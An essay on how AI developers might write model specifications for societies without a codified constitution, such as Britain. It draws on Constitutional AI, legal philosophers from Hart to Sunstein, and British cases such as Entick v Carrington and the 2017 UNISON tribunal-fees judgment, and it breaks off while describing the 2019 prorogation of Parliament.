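# Aligning AI to a society that has never written down its fundamental values

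## Societies without a written statement of values, and models that need one

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical one, making the system comply. Some leading developers now address the normative problem by describing the behaviour they want in a long document, a model specification, and training the model to follow it. The companies call such a document a constitution or a model spec, and the first name can be confused with the constitution of a state.

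A country's own statement of its values would be an obvious source for someone writing a model's specification. Most countries have one supreme constitutional document, usually with a list of rights. Britain and New Zealand do not. They still have fundamental values, meaning commitments that a society treats as reasons to limit or override its ordinary rules and decisions, and their judges and officials appeal to them all the time. But a developer who wants to know what those values are has to look for them in statutes, judgments, habits and opinion, and then decide how much of what they find belongs in the specification.

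### Codified and uncodified constitutions

A state has a codified constitution when a single document contains its fundamental rules and ranks above ordinary law. In an uncodified constitution, those rules are spread across statutes, judgments and customs. Nearly all of Britain's uncodified constitution is written down: Magna Carta of 1215, the Bill of Rights 1689, the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 (which let the elected House of Commons overrule the House of Lords), the Human Rights Act 1998, and several centuries of law reports. Calling such a constitution "unwritten", as people often do, is therefore a mistake. Britain has no single document that collects these sources and no rule that protects them from being changed by an ordinary vote.

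The part with no authoritative text is smaller. It consists mainly of constitutional conventions, which are rules of political practice that officials regard as binding though no court enforces them. For example, the British monarch may legally refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and a refusal now would cause a crisis even though no statute forbids it.

States with codified constitutions also have unwritten rules, so the difference between codified and uncodified states is one of degree. American presidents kept to two terms by custom alone for nearly a century and a half, and the country wrote the limit into its constitution only after Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom. In 2004, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a law to move the capital because it held that Seoul's status was part of the country's customary constitution, although the written text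 does not mention a capital.

Britain's arrangement rests on parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that courts may not strike down an act of parliament. Parliament can make or repeal any law by a simple majority, and no parliament can bind the next, so nothing in the British constitution is entrenched (protected by a special procedure for changing it). Judges do not all describe the doctrine in the same way. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of fox hunting argued that the Hunting Act 2004 was invalid because the Commons had passed it over the Lords' objection, using a procedure that had itself been amended without the Lords' consent. The judges upheld the Act. Lord Hope agreed with the decision, but remarked that Parliament's sovereignty was no longer absolute, if it ever had been, and that the rule of law, as enforced by the courts, was the ultimate control. His remark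 was not part of the decision, and no British court has since refused to apply an act on that ground.

Parliamentary sovereignty makes it harder to specify a model's norms, because the highest legal authority can conflict with the society's deepest values. If Parliament abolished a long-standing right of appeal, the courts would have to apply the statute, but many lawyers and citizens would insist that something fundamental had been lost.

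New Zealand's constitutional arrangements are similar to Britain's. Its Constitution Act 1986 sets out the main organs of government, but it is an ordinary statute, and the rest of the constitution is spread across other statutes, letters patent, judgments, conventions and the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. Parliament has entrenched a few electoral provisions, which can be changed only by a three-quarters majority or a referendum. Israel has moved closer to a written constitution. Its founders promised one by October 1948, but the Knesset could not agree on a text and has passed a series of Basic Laws instead. Israeli courts have treated these as superior to ordinary statutes since the 1990s, though the constitution remains unfinished.

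Australia is at the codified end of the scale because it has a single constitution, in force since 1901, that only a referendum can amend. Yet it has no national bill of rights, only scattered guarantees such as jury trial for serious federal offences and a bar on establishing a religion. The scale measures where a state keeps its rules of government, not how fully a society has stated its values. A drafter working for Australia would find little in its constitution about how an official should treat a citizen.

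Admirers of uncodified constitutions praise their flexibility; the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey called Britain "the most flexible polity in existence". But when two informed people disagree about what a convention requires, they have no text to settle the matter. Officials can leave such a disagreement unresolved for decades, while a developer has to choose something to train the model on this year.

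### How a model acquires norms

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, engineers adjust its billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection. The text is full of people praising, refusing, excusing and complaining, so the model learns these patterns even though nobody gives it moral instruction at this stage. Whose patterns it learns most depends on who wrote the text, which is one reason a model may assume the rules of the wrong country.

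Next come human preference ratings. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those marks. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the usual form the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that the wider the gap in scores, the surer the prediction. The engineers then adjust the original model to produce answers that score highly. The norms at this stage are those of the raters and of the instructions the company hands them, and no one need ever have stated them as principles.

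Training against a written text came later. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called Constitutional AI. They started with a model that had been trained on human ratings to be helpful, and that helped even with requests it should have refused, then trained it further in two stages.

The first stage was supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers gave the helpful model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They then showed it each answer with one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, and asked it first to point out what was harmful and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated both steps several times for each prompt, redrawing the principle each time. Finally, they trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, so that it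 would give answers like the rewritten ones on its first attempt.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave another model both answers and a randomly drawn principle, had it choose one answer in a multiple-choice format, and recorded the probability it assigned to each. These judgments replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on the combined judgments and used its scores to train the final system.

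A page or so of principles thus replaced tens of thousands of human ratings, which made the choice of principles important. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. They thought that later lists should involve more people and vary with where a model is used.

Anthropic published a list of principles for its commercial models in May 2023. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, described the idea behind it as an AI system that "supervises itself, based on a specific list of constitutional ..." (quoted in Çıtak, 2026, *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles*). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to unforeseen situations, which was a reason for replacing them.

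The replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), runs to some eighty pages and mostly explains reasons, with a few absolute prohibitions. In late November 2026, Anthropic's web version still opened with almost the same preface. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions that the text is used in training to generate synthetic data (artificial examples for the model to learn from) and to rank the model's responses.

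OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, usually set zero to three months ahead of how the company's models behave. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic addresses its own text mainly to the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, which is far more often than states usually amend their constitutions.

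These two texts are exceptions in the industry. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, find that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values during training. They exclude Meta's acceptable-use policy, Google's app guidelines and the standing instructions that xAI gives its models. They also note the difference from a state's constitution that matters most here, which is that no democratic process produces a company's text and no independent body rules on disputes about its meaning.

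### Why silence is also a choice

Suppose a developer is training a model for a society that has fundamental values but no authoritative list of them. Even if the developer leaves those values unspecified, the model will have dispositions on questions that touch them. The preference model scores every answer it is given, including answers about matters its makers never considered. If it scores two answers equally, habits left over from pretraining decide between them. If no one derives the model's dispositions from evidence about the society, they will come from the developer's general text, the raters and the data.

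Askell and colleagues write that once Anthropic has decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action" when it comes to Claude's personality and identity. The same reasoning holds for the norms of a particular country, though they do not draw that conclusion.

OpenAI says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, but that it doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that a capable enough model will work out a society's values unaided. Such a model may well predict British judges better than most British lawyers can. But even perfect predictions of what a judge, a minister and most voters would say don't determine whose answer the model should act on when they differ.

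Another reply is to have the model obey the law. Kolt and colleagues make the best case for this, arguing that in a democracy, legal rules come from public and accountable processes that no private company can match. But they present legal alignment as a minimum, to be combined with other approaches, and expect the law to be an incomplete guide in some cases. Where the constitution is uncodified, some of those gaps are important, because a commitment that everyone in government takes for granted may never have needed a statute.

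A developer could also leave the question to whoever is using the model. OpenAI's specification contains many defaults that users can override. This works well for tone or length, but badly when an instruction affects someone other than the user, because that person is not in the conversation.

A company that writes down the values of a country that has never done so may also be taking authority that no one gave it. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers' choices of principles are often opaque and get too little public input or scrutiny, and a specification of "British values" drafted in San Francisco would deserve that criticism. But without a specification, the company would still make the decision instead of the British public, through rating instructions and data selection that outsiders could not read. A written specification at least gives outsiders a text they can object to.

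### Legal approaches and sources of evidence

A society can give its fundamental values legal form in several ways. Under the common law, judges make and develop law by deciding cases. A past decision, called a precedent, gives judges a reason, sometimes a binding one, to decide similar cases the same way. An uncodified constitution combines such judgments with statutes and conventions. A charter is a written list of rights or values with some official force, whether or not courts can strike down laws under it.

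How a drafter finds out what the values are is a separate question from what form they take. The evidence may come from court decisions, from the practice of officials and communities, or from public deliberation, in which members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and record a view. Form and evidence are easy to confuse because courts are involved in both. Judges make some of the law, and their judgments also record what the society has treated as fundamental.

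| Legal approach | Evidence from court decisions | Evidence from practice | Evidence from public deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | The main source, since the judgments are the law | Customs that judges have accepted as law | Little direct role |
| Uncodified constitution | Judgments that name principles such as the rule of law | Conventions, which show in how officials behave | Whether the public still supports a convention |
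| Charter | Rulings on how far a listed right extends | Whether officials honour the list | What the public would add, remove or reword |

Britain uses all of these legal forms at once. The Human Rights Act works as a charter inside an uncodified constitution that rests partly on common law, so a drafter there has to read across the table as well as down it. The columns also differ in authority. A citizens' panel can give good evidence that people care about something without having the power to make it law. A precedent may bind every lower court in the country even though it expresses a value most people no longer hold.

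### The benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office in a country with an uncodified constitution has given its staff an AI assistant. The office has a backlog of appeals. An official asks the assistant to draft a notice to go out with every letter refusing a claim. The official wants it to stress that appeals cost money and rarely succeed, both of which are true. The notice would not change claimants' right to appeal, and no statute mentions such notices.

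The assistant could write the notice as asked. It could include the two facts but add the deadline, the steps for appealing and a place to get free advice. Or it could decline to write something meant to discourage people, and tell the official why. The assistant can't decide among these by searching the statute book. A rule against lying doesn't help either, because the official hasn't asked for anything false.

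Training will still lead the model to favor some version of the letter. Pretraining text contains many discouraging official letters that the model can imitate. Raters who judge a draft by how well it serves the official would probably rate the first version highest, but raters who have had a claim refused might not. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act on behalf of those who instruct it while giving weight to other people's interests, which here include the claimant's. How much weight the claimant's interests should get in this country, against those of an office entitled to manage its own workload, depends on whether the society treats a citizen's unhindered access to an appeal as one of its fundamental values.

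## Deciding what counts as a society's value

Suppose one person claims that the British believe people must be able to challenge official decisions, and another denies it. A drafter has to know what they disagree about before she can look for evidence. The dispute could be about what officials accept, what would best justify officials' past decisions, a morality that citizens would recognise as theirs, or a skill that people exercise but cannot describe. Legal and political philosophers have defended each of these accounts of a society's values.

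Kolt and colleagues take no side among rival theories of law because they want people of different schools to support the use of law in alignment. Someone drafting a list of a society's values can often stay neutral too if the country has a bill of rights, since she would turn to the same text under most theories. Without such a text, her choice of theory changes what goes on the list.

### Hart: what officials accept

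The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguished a habit from a rule. If a group goes to the cinema every Saturday out of habit, nobody minds when one member stays at home. But if the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, the others will criticize a man who keeps his on and think he deserves it. They use the rule as a standard for their own conduct and everyone else's, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice*, reads Hart as claiming that social and legal norms presuppose the spread of this attitude in a community.

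In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart examined how law makes some conduct obligatory. He argued that people treat a rule as an obligation when they press hard for conformity, believe it protects something important in their common life, and know it may require them to do what they would rather not.

A legal system also needs a way to tell which rules belong to it, which Hart called the rule of recognition. In Britain, its core is that whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law. This rule exists because judges and other officials follow it. No statute could have created it, because the statute would have needed the rule to count as law. *In Defense of Hart* quotes his remark that even a very simple rule of recognition unifies what would otherwise be a "discrete unconnected set" of rules. The content of the law is therefore a social fact, which an outsider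 can establish without approving of the law.

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart contrasted a person who accepts a rule and says "It is the law that …" with an observer who says "In England they recognize as law … whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts". A model specification can use a value in either way, by requiring the model to report accurately what the British think or to act on the value itself. Evidence about officials is enough for the report, but acting on the value requires a further decision.

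Hart's test works less well for values than for law. British officials share a test for what is law but not for what is fundamental. Where they disagree about what is fundamental, a drafter looking for shared acceptance will find none. Hart also allowed that, in an extreme case, only the officials might accept the rules, while everyone else merely obeyed. He called such a society "deplorably sheeplike" but thought it could still have a legal system. A drafter who studied official practice there would learn only the officials' values.

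### Dworkin: what best justifies past decisions

Ronald Dworkin argued that judges rely on standards that had passed no such test. One of his examples was *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his grandfather's will. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused him the property, reasoning that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin pointed out that judges weigh principles like this one against each other rather than applying them as rules, since the law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who trespasses on land for long enough may end up owning it.

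*Law's Empire* (1986) turned this into a method with two tests. An interpretation of the law must first fit past decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. Among those that fit, the right one shows the decisions in their best moral light. Dworkin illustrated this with *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, a 1982 House of Lords case. A mother had suffered shock when she reached a hospital two hours after a road accident and found one child dead and the rest of her family injured. Earlier judgments had mostly compensated people who were at the scene. Dworkin thought that at least two principles could explain those judgments. One is that people should be compensated for any injury a careless driver could reasonably foresee. The other makes an exception when the cost to drivers would be crushing and out of proportion to their fault. Both fit, so a judge has to ask which principle is better.

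On this view, a society can hold a value that nobody has ever stated, as long as the value is part of the best justification of what the society has done. The view suits an uncodified constitution, and it explains how a lawyer can sensibly argue that everyone has so far misread their own tradition.

But the second test allows the interpreter's own politics to influence the result. Caputo (2025) compares AI models to judges in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, and cites the same example to show that precedent can support several outcomes equally well. Caputo notes that the decision-maker then chooses by considerations such as justice or policy. A judge who does this holds public office, gives reasons and faces appeal, while a drafter at an AI company has none of these constraints. Dworkin would reply that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer, but even if he is right, the company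 still doesn't know whose answer to use.

### Walzer: what members can recognise as theirs

The political philosopher Michael Walzer looked for values well beyond the courts. His *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985) describes three ways of doing moral philosophy. Some philosophers claim to discover moral truths, and others invent principles by a procedure that anyone could accept. Walzer preferred the third way, which is to interpret the morality people already have. He compared an invented morality to a well-designed hotel room. Strangers thrown together might all agree on it, but people with homes have no duty to move in. He compared an existing morality to a house that one family has filled with belongings and added to without a plan for generations.

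A global company's general specification is useful when an AI has to serve people from many societies at once. Problems start when the company assumes that the same defaults will also suit everyone within their own society.

Interpreting a morality is different from polling people about it. Walzer argued that the best reading of a poem isn't the sum of its readers' responses, and may be one that no reader had thought of. The readers are still the effective authority, because an interpreter has to offer the reading for their approval, and they can change their minds later. He thought an account of a morality succeeds only if the people who live by it recognise themselves in it, though their recognition isn't enough to show that it succeeds. A drafter can check for this recognition by showing people the sentence she has written about them.

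Walzer had already applied the approach to justice in *Spheres of Justice*. According to Dworkin's 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer held that a society's conventions give each kind of good, such as medicine, a social meaning and its own principle of fair distribution. Dworkin objected that without a correct moral theory, people will never agree which interpretation is better. Walzer insisted in a letter to the magazine that nobody can distribute goods until they understand what those goods mean to the people concerned. He added in the lectures that theories need interpreting too. John Rawls's difference principle, for example, permits only inequalities that benefit the worst off, and scholars have written extensively about how much equality that requires.

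A harder objection concerns societies whose shared meanings are cruel. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books complained that Walzer's sympathies were so broad that he could view the Indian caste system calmly. Walzer's lectures partly answer this objection. Rulers have to present their position as serving everyone, so they proclaim principles that their critics can later use against them. French revolutionaries used "equality" to mean equality before the law and careers open to talent, and socialists used the same word to demand more. This kind of criticism works wherever rulers promise something to the people at the bottom, but much less well where they promise nothing.

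### Oakeshott and Hayek: what a summary leaves out

Michael Oakeshott, a British political philosopher, would have distrusted attempts to write down a society's values. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1962), he separated technical knowledge, which can be written in a book, from practical knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside those who have it. A cookery book is useful only to someone who already knows something about cooking. He thought political doctrines abridge a tradition in the same way. American and French readers took John Locke's *Second Treatise* as a guide to political action, but Oakeshott considered it a summary of how the English already conducted their affairs.

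The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people follow many rules they cannot state. Small children, for example, speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them grammar. Hayek thought a sense of justice works the same way. In his view, a good judge puts into words a rule that people already follow, though the words never capture the whole rule.

If they are right, any list of British values is an incomplete summary, and a model that follows it to the letter will be like someone trying to cook from a recipe book without ever having seen a kitchen. The comparison is imperfect because a model may pick up from pretraining some of the knowledge that Oakeshott thought no manual could teach. But the model learns from what people wrote, and people seldom write down what they all take for granted.

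There is also the practical objection that nobody can check or contest a value that exists only as a skill, and the people most skilled in a practice are often those it serves best. Walzer makes a related complaint about Oakeshott, who looked for a tradition's hints only in behaviour and everyday arrangements and refused to look for them in general concepts such as liberty. A people's principles, ceremonies and public excuses are part of its morality too. Leaving them out also leaves out the contradictions between what people profess and what they do, which is where most criticism starts.

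### Agreement without shared reasons

These theories all seem to need more agreement than a modern country has. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that a country can manage with less. People often reach what he called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they accept an outcome or a modest principle while disagreeing about why. Three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third in the hope of new medicines. Sunstein thought judges do well to rely on such agreements, because they can then decide a case without telling the losing side that its deepest convictions are false.

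Outcomes alone are enough for a model to handle cases that resemble those people have already settled, but for new cases it also needs their reasons. Suppose three citizens agree that anyone refused a benefit should be able to appeal. One thinks that officials make mistakes, another thinks that it is degrading to lose an income without a hearing, and the third distrusts the state. If an office then automates its decisions and makes fewer mistakes than the appeal tribunal does, the citizen who cared only about mistakes may stop supporting the right to appeal, while the other two will not. A model trained only on the old outcomes will still extrapolate one way or the other, but its developer won't have chosen which.

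Writing down a single reason for a shared outcome settles a dispute that the citizens had managed to leave open. A better entry would state the outcome, list the main reasons people give for it, and mark the cases where those reasons lead to different decisions, so that the model refers those cases to a person. Kolt and colleagues point out that legal institutions make decision-makers give reasons partly so that others can oversee them. A model can also give its reason without claiming that the whole country shares it.

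### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone drafting a model's instructions does the same whenever she tells the model to behave in some way because people in a country do. Their behavior may be unjust, and they may think so themselves.

Duelling, for example, passed Hart's test for a social rule among people who condemned it. It was more than a habit, because gentlemen despised a man who declined a challenge, and he generally felt the disgrace. In 1804 Alexander Hamilton, a former US treasury secretary, accepted a challenge from Aaron Burr and died of his wound. He left a statement explaining that he opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds, but that refusing to conform to "public prejudice" would have ended his usefulness in politics.

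Hart would have accepted that result, because he distinguished positive morality, which a group actually shares, from critical morality, the principles by which anyone may judge it. A description of the duelling code doesn't settle whether anyone should have obeyed it. This distinction keeps judgments out of the description of a society's values, but it gives the drafter no guidance on how to use that description.

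Dworkin made moral judgement part of identifying a society's values. An interpreter of duelling would ask what could justify the practice, might settle on the respect that equals owe one another, and could conclude that an apology serves that respect better than a duel does. If no decent principle could justify a practice, the interpreter would take none from it. The method therefore filters out injustice only as well as the interpreter can recognise it.

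The kind of critic Walzer describes would argue against duelling by quoting the duellists' own religion and law of murder. Walzer wrote that the same people "who act badly create and sustain the standards" by which they know they are acting badly. He also recognised a minimal code, found almost everywhere, against murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. Critics can appeal to this code when local standards fail.

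Oakeshott thought a society's arrangements could be criticised only for not cohering with one another. He thought the only cogent reason for giving women the vote was that they already had the standing of citizens in most other important respects. By the same reasoning, duelling was indefensible once gentlemen took their other quarrels to court. But this reasoning seems backwards, because women with fewer rights would have had a weaker case for the vote.

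Whichever of these accounts the drafter uses, she has to make a moral judgment of her own. At the least, she has to hold that a model should respect the values of the people it serves, and decide what limits that respect should have.

### Law as the best record

In *Law Informs Code*, legal informatics researcher John Nay (2023) argues that AI should learn society's values from democratically made law. He concedes that law partly reflects historical power, but considers it the most legitimate source available.

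Nay argues largely by comparing law with ethics. Moral philosophers have no unified theory precise enough to build with, no settled precedents, no agreed way to test an answer, and no procedure for persuading the public to accept one theory or for revising it as opinion changes. Courts and legislatures supply all of these for law. Fear of liability also gives companies a commercial reason to want a law-abiding model. Nay ranks opinion polls second. Pollsters ask mainly about mainstream issues, and the wording of a question can change the result, whereas legislators who misjudge the public may lose their seats.

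Kolt and colleagues revive the case more cautiously, treating law as only a minimum. They admire the law's detail, which they trace to the real disputes courts have had to resolve. That origin also limits what law can show, because judges rarely rule on what nobody contests. English law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, yet hardly anyone in England thinks it acceptable for a passer-by to watch a child drown in a pond. A drafter who worked only from the law reports would miss that conviction. Nay acknowledges that law does not address many important values, and Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that it encodes only a small part of what a community values.

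Power also distorts the record. British women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928, so legislators before then risked little by ignoring them. Hayek, a strong admirer of judge-made law, admitted that one class had shaped much of the law governing masters and servants, landlords and tenants, and creditors and debtors, and had mistaken its own interests for justice. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law can amplify inequality, and suggest international human rights as one possible check. They also warn that a model free to choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

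Nay suggests treating recent legislation as more current evidence of public attitudes, though he leaves open how much weight different laws should get. Neither work addresses a further difficulty this creates under an uncodified constitution. In Britain, a recent act may conflict with an older fundamental value that ought to restrain it, and the statute book doesn't rank the two. Some laws also carry no moral message; Nay's example is the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

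Law is the best place to start looking for a society's values, because officials make it in public and other people argue over it in detail. A statute or judgment can show that a society has recognised a value, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the society doesn't hold it.

### A working checklist

A drafter can turn these arguments into questions to ask about any candidate value. Each answer needs evidence, and a "no" suggests that the candidate is not one of the society's values.

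| Question | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|
| Do people criticise those who depart from it, and treat the departure as a good reason for criticism? | A habit |
| Do people invoke it against valid rules and decisions, including those of a government they support? | A policy |
| Do people uphold it for those they dislike, and when it costs them something? | A majority opinion |
| Do people with different moral outlooks accept what it requires in ordinary cases? | The doctrine of one group |
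| Do people with little power recognise it as theirs? | The rulers' picture of themselves |
| Can someone defend it without excusing cruelty or deceit? | A value the model should describe but not act on |

"People must be able to challenge official decisions" is a strong candidate for a fundamental value in Britain. In 2004 the government dropped a clause in an asylum bill that would have stopped the ordinary courts from reviewing the asylum tribunal's decisions. It had a large majority in the Commons and no court had ordered it to drop the clause, but judges, lawyers and members of both Houses had objected. They treated access to a court as a reason to limit what Parliament should enact, and they did so on behalf of asylum seekers, who had no vote and little public support. This is good evidence that the commitment is more than a habit, a policy or a majority opinion.

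The value should not include a right to any particular kind of appeal, because governments change how people can challenge official decisions as they change other policies. Since 2013, most British benefit claimants have had to ask the department to reconsider its decision before they can go to a tribunal. The Immigration Act 2014 removed many rights of appeal against immigration decisions but left the courts' power of review in place.

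The commitment is also easy to defend, since officials make mistakes that the person affected is often the first to notice, and people can defend it from several moral positions, as the three citizens did. It is less certain whether people with little power see it as theirs. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers and legislators, and a right that looks fundamental to them may look useless to a claimant who has never managed to use it, so a drafter would have to ask claimants.

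In the invented benefits office, the checklist sorts the considerations behind the notice. The wish to reduce the backlog is a policy. If the office has always sent curt letters, that is a habit, and if most voters think too many people appeal, that is a majority opinion. If the country resembles Britain, the ability to challenge a decision is a fundamental value, and the assistant's specification should include it. But the official's notice leaves everyone able to appeal, so the drafter still needs evidence that this value includes not being discouraged from appealing by the office that made the decision.

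## Finding values in court decisions

For most of their history, British judges have had no list of rights to apply. When someone complained that an official had gone too far, the judges looked at what earlier decisions had protected. Lawyers call the rights recognised this way common-law rights. The judgments set out the facts, the arguments and the reasons, so a drafter can follow how the judges arrived at a right and consider whether she would have reached the same conclusion.

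### A search with no law behind it

In November 1762, four of the king's messengers entered the London house of John Entick, who wrote for a weekly paper called *The Monitor*. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state who considered the paper seditious, had given them a warrant to arrest Entick and seize his books and papers. They searched his rooms and drawers for four hours, read what they chose and took some of it away. Entick sued them for trespass, and a jury set his damages at £300, to be paid if the judges found the search unlawful.

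*Entick v Carrington* (1765) decided whether a secretary of state could authorise such a search. The judges started from the rule that anyone who sets foot on another person's land without permission is a trespasser unless he can justify it by law. The messengers therefore had to point to a law, and Entick won because no statute or earlier decision gave Halifax this power. The messengers' lawyers argued that secretaries of state had issued such warrants ever since the Revolution of 1688, but the judges thought a practice that began then was too modern to be law. The lawyers also argued that it was better to seize a libel before anyone published it, and the judges replied that Parliament could make such searches lawful if it agreed.

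### General words in a statute

Modern officials can usually point to a statute, so disputes are more often about how much a vaguely worded statute allows. In *Regina v. Secretary of State for the Home Department Ex Parte Simms* (1999), two men serving life sentences for murder said they were innocent and wanted journalists to investigate. The prisons would admit the journalists only if they signed a promise not to publish anything from the interviews. The home secretary relied on an act that let him make rules for the "regulation and management of prisons".

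The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether those words allowed a ban on interviews about a possible wrongful conviction. Lord Steyn relied on evidence from a journalist, who listed about sixty cases over ten years in which reporters had helped to uncover a miscarriage of justice, and from an experienced solicitor, who explained that hardly anyone takes on such a case without meeting the prisoner. Nothing showed that earlier interviews had harmed prison discipline. The court ruled the policy unlawful but left the prison rules standing, because it read them as not authorising a complete ban.

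That way of reading rests on the principle of legality, the rule that courts will not read general words in a statute as removing a basic right. In *Ex p. Simms*, Lord Hoffmann reconciled this rule with parliamentary sovereignty by explaining that Parliament can legislate against fundamental rights, but must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". If judges gave general words their widest meaning, members of Parliament might take away a right without noticing.

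The principle can help a drafter because judges are treating something as fundamental when they insist on clear words before letting an official interfere with it. But the principle doesn't specify which interests deserve this protection, so judges have to look to earlier cases.

### The price of a tribunal claim

The fullest recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). Employment tribunals hear most claims about unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination at work. They were free to use until July 2013, when the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, introduced fees under a 2007 act that let him "prescribe fees". Workers then had to pay £390 to reach a hearing over unpaid wages and £1,200 over unfair dismissal. The government wanted to shift some of the cost from taxpayers to users, and hoped to encourage settlements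 and discourage weak claims.

After the fees were introduced, claims as a whole fell by 66 to 70 per cent and stayed down, and the simpler ones fell furthest. Officials had assumed that each £100 of fees would reduce claims by 1 to 5 per cent, which meant that a £390 fee would cut the simpler claims by a fifth at most. In its own review, the Ministry of Justice estimated that an improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8 per cent, and concluded that the fees had caused a sharp and lasting fall.

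The government had planned to exempt poorer claimants. It expected at least 24 per cent of claimants to pay nothing and another 53 per cent to get a reduction. By 2016, only about 29 per cent were getting either, partly because anyone with £3,000 in savings had to pay in full, whatever their income. The Lord Chancellor could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year when people brought 86,130 individual claims.

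No claimant gave evidence of having been unable to pay. But the ministry estimated from a survey that about 8,000 people in one year had not pursued claims because, they said, they couldn't afford the fees. It suggested they might have meant only that they would have had to give up some non-essential spending. The trade union UNISON, which brought the case, answered with worked examples, including a single mother employed full-time as a university secretary. Her take-home income was £2,041 a month, £232 less than a research charity's estimate of what she and her child needed for an acceptable standard of living. The Lord Chancellor replied that she could save £202 a month by spending nothing on clothes, personal goods, social activities or alcohol. Even then, she would have needed two months to save for a simple claim and three and a half for a complex one, and claims usually had to be started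 within three months.

The Court of Appeal had rejected UNISON's case because the figures couldn't show whether people were unable to pay or had chosen not to. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Lord Reed's judgment drew on the old authorities. Magna Carta promised in 1215 that the king would not sell, deny or delay justice. Lord Reed read this as a guarantee of access to the courts, though not as a ban on court fees. The jurists Edward Coke, in the seventeenth century, and William Blackstone, in the eighteenth, considered the courts open to every subject who had been wronged.

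Twentieth-century judges turned this general idea into a rule about official power. In 1920 they struck down a regulation that stopped people from bringing certain cases without a minister's consent, because no act had expressly authorised such a restriction. Later judges applied the same reasoning to partial obstacles, such as a prison rule that made a governor hold back an inmate's application to a court until an internal inquiry had finished. They also held that even an authorised restriction may go no further than its purpose requires. In the 1990s the High Court applied these decisions to court fees, and declared fees of £120 and £500 unlawful because the rules no longer exempted people like the claimant, who was living on £58 a week.

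By 2017, therefore, Lord Reed could ask whether the words "prescribe fees" authorised a minister to prevent people from reaching a tribunal. The Lord Chancellor accepted that they did not. They still disagreed about the facts, but Lord Reed needed to find only a real risk that the fees were keeping people out. He inferred that risk from how far the number of claims had fallen, since people who have been sacked or cheated of wages seldom decide whether to go to a tribunal the way they decide what to buy. He added that a fee isn't affordable if a family can pay it only by giving up ordinary and reasonable spending for months.

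A fee can also stop workers from bringing claims even when they can afford it. A quarter of those who won claims for unpaid wages received less than £500, and about a third of all successful claimants never received any of the money. Few sensible people would pay £390 when they might win so little or never be paid. The government also couldn't justify the fees by their results. The proportion of claims that succeeded went down, so the fees weren't filtering out weak claims, and nobody had shown that lower fees would raise less money. The court quashed the whole scheme as unlawful from the day it began.

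The judgment also argues that access to courts benefits people who never bring a claim, so valuing it doesn't require sympathy for claimants. The government's impact assessment had assumed that a tribunal claim benefits only the people involved in it. Lord Reed replied that everyone relies on rules that other people's cases established, and that employers respect workers' rights partly because workers can enforce them.

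### The suspension of Parliament

In August 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament (end its session, which prevents either House from meeting). The prorogation was to start between 9 and 12 September and last until 14 October. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and most members of the House of Commons opposed leaving without an agreement. Three senior judges in England held that the advice was a political matter that no court could rule on. Scotland's appeal court held that the advice was unlawful.

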